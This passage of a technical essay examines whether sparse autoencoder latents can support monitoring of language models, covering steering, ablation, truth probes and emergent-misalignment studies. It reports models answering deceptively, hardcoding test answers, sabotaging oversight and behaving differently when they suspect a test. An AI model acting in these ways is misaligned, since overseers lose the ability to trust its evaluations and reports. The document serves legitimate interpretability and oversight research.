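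Later work offers a more reassuring explanation for some of the disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues report that Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents which change between runs carry little of the signal and fall into small subspaces that recur. This looks like the rotation problem on a small scale, where training finds the right subspace but not a unique set of directions within it. If so, an overseer could monitor the whole subspace.

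Agreement between runs doesn't prove that their latents are correct. In Delisle and Tan's tests, SAEs with a plain L1 penalty shared 95 to 100 percent of their most important latents, but the same penalty rewards absorption. Two runs could easily both learn a latent for female names that doesn't activate on "Lily".

### Where recovery succeeds

Recovery is still possible. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features are an optimal solution when they are extremely rare and no two of their directions have a positive cosine. When features are that rare, almost every activation contains at most one, so there is nothing to merge. The condition on directions is restrictive because a space with d dimensions has room for at most 2d such directions. The limit for Gemma 2 2B is 4,608, and most of its dictionaries have more latents than that. *How Optimality Structures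 Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) mentions another result, that if the features are sparse enough, only the true features minimise an approximate version of the loss.

The experiments on artificial data are somewhat more encouraging than the theorems. TopK recovered nearly all of 3,200 features in a crowded space, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEs recovered all 50 correlated features when L0 was set correctly. They also found that JumpReLU SAEs tended to settle near the correct L0 over a wide range of penalties. But TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where Korznikov and colleagues' baselines came about as close to TopK as to the other designs. Success on artificial data is therefore weak evidence that a design will find a language model's features.

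Developers can also change the SAE's training objective or design. *C²R* adds a term that compares latents across the samples in a batch and encourages each latent to represent a complete feature, rather than whichever fragment gives the lowest loss on a single sample. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* attributes part of the problem to the encoder, because one linear map and a threshold are probably too simple to compute the best sparse code. It changes the design to bring SAEs closer to methods that have guarantees. Such changes may make reconstruction somewhat worse, because absorption and merging let an SAE reach the same error with fewer latents.

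### Latents that are useful without being the model's own

An overseer may not need the model's own features. A latent that represents chemistry and weapons together detects chemical weapons well, whether or not the model has a single feature for them. Korznikov and colleagues discuss a related defence, that groups of latents may be meaningful even if single ones are not. They argue that the results from five-latent probes weaken this defence, because the best baseline's accuracy was only 3 to 8 percent lower than the trained SAE's in relative terms.

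In the table, the trained SAE's five-latent probe is wrong 15 percent of the time and the best baseline's 20 percent, so the SAE's probe makes about a quarter fewer errors even though the gap in accuracy is small. That gap grows from 0.03 with one latent to 0.05 with five, as one would expect if the SAE had spread some concepts over several latents.

Reading latents in groups can compensate for absorption. An alarm that goes off when either the latent for female names or the one for "Lily" is active will catch every female name. In the merging example, the overseer would add the merged latent to the one for the second feature. But this uses more of the read budget, since a general latent with 50 absorbed exceptions needs 51 readings. The overseer also has to know which exceptions exist. A probe can find them if the overseer has labels. Otherwise, reading the general latent's own examples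 will not help, because the latent is inactive on the exceptions.

An overseer can still test a latent without knowing what the model's own features are. The method Tian and colleagues used needs only examples that activate the latent and a language model to write similar ones. Repeating the test on a second SAE from another training run would show whether a failure is specific to one SAE. Like the query pairs in *Safe-SAIL*, the method works much better for testing latents that represent topics than for testing one that represents a concealed intention to deceive.

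## Whether the chosen features affect what the model does

The fourth premise is that features chosen for how well they reconstruct the model's activations also affect what the model does. Researchers test this by changing a feature and observing the model's behaviour.

### Signs and causes

Suppose two directions in a model's activations, u and v, both indicate when the model is about to deceive, but its later layers use only u. A monitor on either direction has an AUROC of 1. Erasing the signal along u stops the deception because u helps cause it, but erasing the signal along v does not, since v is only a sign of it.

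A warning system can use a feature that accompanies a behaviour without causing it. The main risk is that further training could remove the feature but leave the behaviour unchanged, and the alarm would then fail without anyone noticing. A feature that helps cause the behaviour can also make a bad alarm if it activates on harmless text. For example, a latent for persuasive writing may contribute to manipulation, but it would also activate on advertisements.

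Explaining why the model deceived requires identifying a cause. In an audit, a latent that merely correlates with deception can suggest where to look, but developers who plan to retrain the model or suppress a latent should first find out whether that latent contributes to the problem.

### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a feature. With SAE latents, it has four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of prompts and record what it does.
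2. Run it again up to the SAE's layer, and subtract the contributions of the chosen latents S from the activation: new x = x − Σ zᵢwᵢ, with the sum over S.
3. Let the later layers continue from the new activation, and compare the output with the first run.
4. Repeat with the same number of random latents, and check that the output still makes sense.

Subtracting the latents' contributions from the activation, instead of replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction, preserves the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Any change in behaviour therefore comes from removing the latents' contributions and not from the SAE's error.

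Steering adds a feature, usually at every token:

new x = x + αw

A developer steers a well-behaved model with a positive α to see whether the bad behaviour appears, and a misbehaving model with a negative α to see whether the bad behaviour stops. A large enough α makes any model write nonsense, so researchers often cap the share of incoherent answers, for instance at 10 percent.

Ablation and steering can give different results. If the later layers in the example responded to whichever of u and v was stronger, ablating either one alone would change nothing, but steering with either would produce the behaviour. So an ablation that changes nothing doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant. Successful steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that it normally does, especially if α is far above the feature's usual strength.

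### Taking a truth probe apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used ablation to find out which parts of a probe matter to the model. They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 9B factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. Their probe was a direction that separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then ranked the 16,384 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE in two ways. The first was by alignment with the probe, |p·wᵢ|, where p is the probe's direction. The second was by how sensitive the answer is to each latent:

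sensitivityᵢ = E|∂M/∂zᵢ|

Here M is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". The top 100 latents in each ranking had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

They also trained a weight for each latent so that a few latents together would reproduce the probe's score on real activations. The table compares the effects of removing 16 latents chosen each way. Every answer was still a valid "True" or "False".

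| Latents removed | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to reproduce the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 percent of answers, so the direction influences the model. The latents most aligned with it account for only about a third of that effect. Subtracting an inactive latent changes nothing, and neither ranking accounts for whether a latent is active.

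The first row of the table is the most useful for an overseer. Sixteen latents that reproduce the probe's readings changed almost as many answers as the whole direction did. This fits the earlier point that latents can closely match a probe's direction and still reproduce its readings poorly. The results mainly discredit one way of choosing latents, as Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge, although the paper's title suggests a broad gap between what probes detect and what models use.

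The size of the effect is also uncertain. The paper's most striking contrast, 27 percent of answers changed versus 6 percent, comes from removing a larger set of 54 shared latents. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents on half the statements and tested them on the other half, removing the shared latents changed 12.2 percent of answers and removing the probe-specific ones changed 8.5 percent. All these results come from one layer of one model.

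Removing the latents also did not make the model more honest. In one test of 800 statements, removing them changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. The latents evidently affect the model's behaviour by pushing it towards answering "True", but that is not the same as controlling deception.

A second probe shows why the SAE needs to be checked first. It uses activations from Qwen3-8B to distinguish honest code from code that hardcodes the answers to visible tests. Its average margin was 3.84, with 1.00 coming from the *Qwen-Scope* SAE's reconstruction and 2.84 from what the SAE left out. Removing the latents most aligned with the probe flipped about a third of its predictions on the reconstruction, but almost none on the real activation. Because the SAE left out about three quarters of this reward-hacking signal, the second premise had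 already failed, and ablating latents could not have tested the fourth.

### Reading a feature and writing it

A latent can also pass one causal test and fail the other. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied this in a tiny network that compresses 32 known features into 8 numbers and keeps 22 of the features. He trained a good SAE with 4 active latents and a deliberately poor one with 13. For each feature, he chose the latent whose direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity with the feature's direction and tested it in two ways.

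The read test presents only that feature, removes the latent's contribution and measures how specific the effect is:

specificity = drop in the feature's output / average change in the other outputs

The write test uses inputs that lack the feature, forces the latent on, and measures in the same way whether the feature's output rises. A quick check before either test is to count how often the latent activates when the feature is present.

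In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents (77 percent) never activated when their feature was presented. Bal says a system that responded automatically to such latents might be acting on noise, since it would be responding to something other than the feature. He identifies only one of the 17 as passing the standard bar, a cosine of at least 0.90, though his abstract presents the 77 percent as a share of features that passed. That one had a cosine of 0.92. When he retrained both SAEs with a repeatable procedure, 3 of the 18 passing matches in the poor SAE (17 percent) and 2 of 22 in the good one (9 percent) never activated. These lower figures are a fairer measure of what the cosine test misses in this toy network.

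The failures in the good SAE came from pairs of features that the network stores in opposite directions. A latent along the first feature's direction activates when the first feature is present. When the second is present, the projection is negative and ReLU sets it to zero, so a monitor on the latent misses the second feature. Yet giving the same latent a negative value raises the output of the second feature, with a specificity of 310 in one case.

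This may be less serious for a monitor than it sounds. An overseer who read the projection instead of the latent's strength would see a large negative number. The good SAE probably also has another latent for the second feature. Each feature is present on 5 percent of inputs with a mean squared strength of one third, so leaving out two features would add about 0.033 to the error if their directions have length 1, but Bal reports a total error of only about 0.011 for SAEs of this design. The matching therefore probably paired the feature with the wrong latent because it ignored the sign.

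Bal also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, with a lower threshold of 0.5 because the concepts' true directions are unknown. Only seven matches met the threshold, and one of them never activated. With so few matches, the true share that never activate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 to 58 percent. More worryingly, a single latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

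His advice is sound, even though the numbers are weak. Latents used for monitoring should pass the read test, latents used for steering should pass the write test, and developers should repeat the tests whenever they retrain the SAE. Checking for activation takes very little effort and would have caught every latent that failed in this way.

### Readable latents and effective ones

It is tempting to assume that a latent with a clear meaning is also one that the model uses. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested a version of this assumption on 90 SAEs for three language models. The SAEs covered five designs and six levels of sparsity. The interpretability score comes from an automated test of labels like the one described earlier. For the steering score, a judge rates from 0 to 2 whether the steered text expresses the concept (C), follows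 the instruction (I) and is fluent (F):

steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A zero on any of the three makes the score zero.

The rank correlation (Kendall's coefficient) between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. This is the share of SAE pairs ranked the same way on both scores minus the share ranked in opposite ways. In a randomly chosen pair, the more interpretable SAE is also better for steering about 65 percent of the time. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, in the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active latents, and disappeared in those with several hundred.

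The same study then picked latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence, measured from the k most likely next tokens:

confidence measure = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_k) / k

Choosing latents with large changes in either direction raised steering scores by 52.5 percent on average compared with the best earlier selection rule. Among these latents, the correlation between steering scores and interpretability was about zero. That may partly be because selection made the SAEs' steering scores more alike, which leaves less variation to predict from interpretability.

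The comparison is between whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the readable latents within one SAE are its most effective ones. It also covers only steering, and a latent that steers badly may still be a good indicator. But an overseer shouldn't take a convincing label as evidence that a latent influences the model.

### Latents behind emergent misalignment

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, used SAE latents to investigate emergent misalignment, the general bad behaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. The SAE had 2.1 million latents and was trained on activations from a middle layer of GPT-4o. The researchers ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, then selected latents by contrast, ranking them by how much their average activation had increased. The SAE had learned these latents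 by reconstructing activations, but the ranking did not take reconstruction into account.

Researchers steered the model with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10 percent of answers incoherent. Steering against these latents reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The strongest of the ten was a "toxic persona" latent, which activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others activate on sarcasm.

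The toxic persona latent ranked only tenth originally, and another of the final ten ranked 573rd. The contrast greatly narrowed the search, but without the steering step an auditor could easily have blamed the wrong latents.

The toxic persona latent separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. It also became substantially more active when as little as 5 percent of the training data was bad, although the models still scored 0 percent on the misalignment evaluation. The evaluation detected misalignment at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. The rise at 5 percent could be an early warning or a false alarm. A result from a model trained to cheat on coding problems supports the early warning interpretation. The latent was also more active in that model, which scored 0 percent on the same evaluation but showed more deception and sabotage of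 oversight.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same two-way steering test to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with public SAEs.

Latents that became less active also affected behaviour. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, the latent whose activation had fallen most was one that is most active at the start of an assistant's reply. Steering it back up brought misalignment below 1 percent in every misaligned model, with less than 1 percent of answers incoherent. But many of the latents that best restored good behaviour caused little misalignment when steered down in the original model. Testing them only by suppressing them in the original model would have made them look unimportant, and alarms that respond only to rising activity would have missed their decline.

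### Choosing latents by attribution

Selection by contrast needs two versions of a model, and the latents that change most need not cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore worked with a single model that sometimes answered well and sometimes badly. For an activation x and a completion of the prompt, they estimate a latent's contribution as

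attribution = −(g·w)((x − x̄)·w)

where x̄ is the average activation and g is the gradient of the completion's loss. This is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise if the projection onto w went back to its average. It is large only if the direction is unusually present and also made the completion more likely. A gradient alone would find latents that could have caused the completion, even if they were inactive, which is probably one reason the sensitivity ranking did so badly on the truth probe.

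Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 35 pairs of completions from a misaligned model, each with a good and a bad completion of the same prompt. For each latent, they subtracted its attribution for the good completions from its attribution for the bad ones. They kept the 100 latents with the largest differences and tested each by steering. This set contained more latents that could increase or reduce misalignment than the set of 100 whose activations differed most between models. They found the same with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately.

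The same latent had the highest attribution in both cases. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53 percent and inappropriate validation by 40 percent, more than any other latent tested. The web text that activates it most strongly is long, heated political argument, so it would be a poor way to detect either behaviour, even though the steering results are stronger evidence of a causal role for it than for almost any other latent in the study.

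Attribution requires someone to have already sorted the completions into good and bad, so it is a method for explaining a known problem.

### Latents in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has used both kinds of selection in the system cards it publishes with new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) compares the model's internal representations during training. According to Hua's summary in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, latents related to evaluations, including one for "AI safety", became active more often during post-training, and the model more often recognized that it was being tested.

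To test whether this recognition affected behaviour, Anthropic steered the model along these latents and along directions from contrasting prompts, one presenting a scenario as fiction and the other as real. Suppressing the representations made the model mention less often that it might be in a test, and sometimes made it misbehave more. According to *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, the steered model was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

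Changing the representations changed the behaviour, which is stronger evidence than an activation pattern alone. The role of test awareness is less certain. The model may behave worse because it no longer suspects a test, but steering against a latent for AI safety might also weaken good behaviour directly. Steering with directions that separate fiction from reality is less open to this objection, so agreement between the two kinds of steering is stronger evidence than either result alone.

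In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes trying three interpretability methods as practical tools in the alignment assessment. They were SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations). The NLA audits of this model, described earlier, are another example of interpretability used in this way.

Two months later, Anthropic selected latents for Claude Mythos Preview by gradient attribution. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the model's system card, describes these latents as causally important and places the SAE they came from about two thirds of the way through the model. Their labels included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". An intervention would still have to confirm that they affect the model's behavior.

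### Discovery and detection

These audits support the argument that unsupervised features are better for discovering unknown problems than for detecting known ones. An overseer with labelled examples can train a probe on the whole activation, and latents usually add little, as in the DeepMind jailbreak study. Without labels, the overseer needs a short list of named candidates that includes something relevant. A person checks each candidate only once, so the list can still be useful if most of it is wrong.

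Wang and colleagues at OpenAI ranked the latents again using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona latent and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100. A random 100 of the 2.1 million latents would have about 1 chance in 5,000 of including any of the four. Even if the other 96 were irrelevant, an auditor could read the passages for all 100 in a few days. An alarm would be much less useful if 96 percent of its alerts were false. Wang and colleagues also report that they reached testable hypotheses faster with SAEs than with simpler methods for finding directions in activations.

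But the test was easier than a real search would be. As they point out, the misbehaviour was already known, a model could grade it easily, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the misaligned features were likely to be among those that changed most. After months of varied training, thousands of harmless latents might change more. Anthropic's hidden-motive test is closer to real discovery because the auditing agent had to find the cause itself, and SAEs did not reliably help it.

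Critics also question whether contrasts find the intended features. Tiwari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ma and colleagues in which latents selected by contrast as "reasoning features" often responded to words that accompany reasoning. An auditor who searched for deception this way could end up with a latent for apologies. Steering can expose such mistakes, but OpenAI's steering tests relied on a grader that checked for a behaviour specified in advance. Wang and colleagues say they don't know how well the steering step would work without such a grader. An auditor could still steer with each candidate latent and read what the model writes, or use the change in token confidence to find latents that have any effect on the output. Neither method has been shown to reveal an unknown form of misbehaviour.

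Auditors may not need activations to discover misbehaviour. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models can find unfamiliar misbehaviour from how users respond in real conversations. This is probably the better starting point for problems that users notice, since it begins with behaviour that occurred. But users can't react to a model's suspicion or plan before it affects a reply. Latents might reveal such a state earlier, but until the state changes the model's behaviour somewhere, an auditor has no natural effect to test the latents against.
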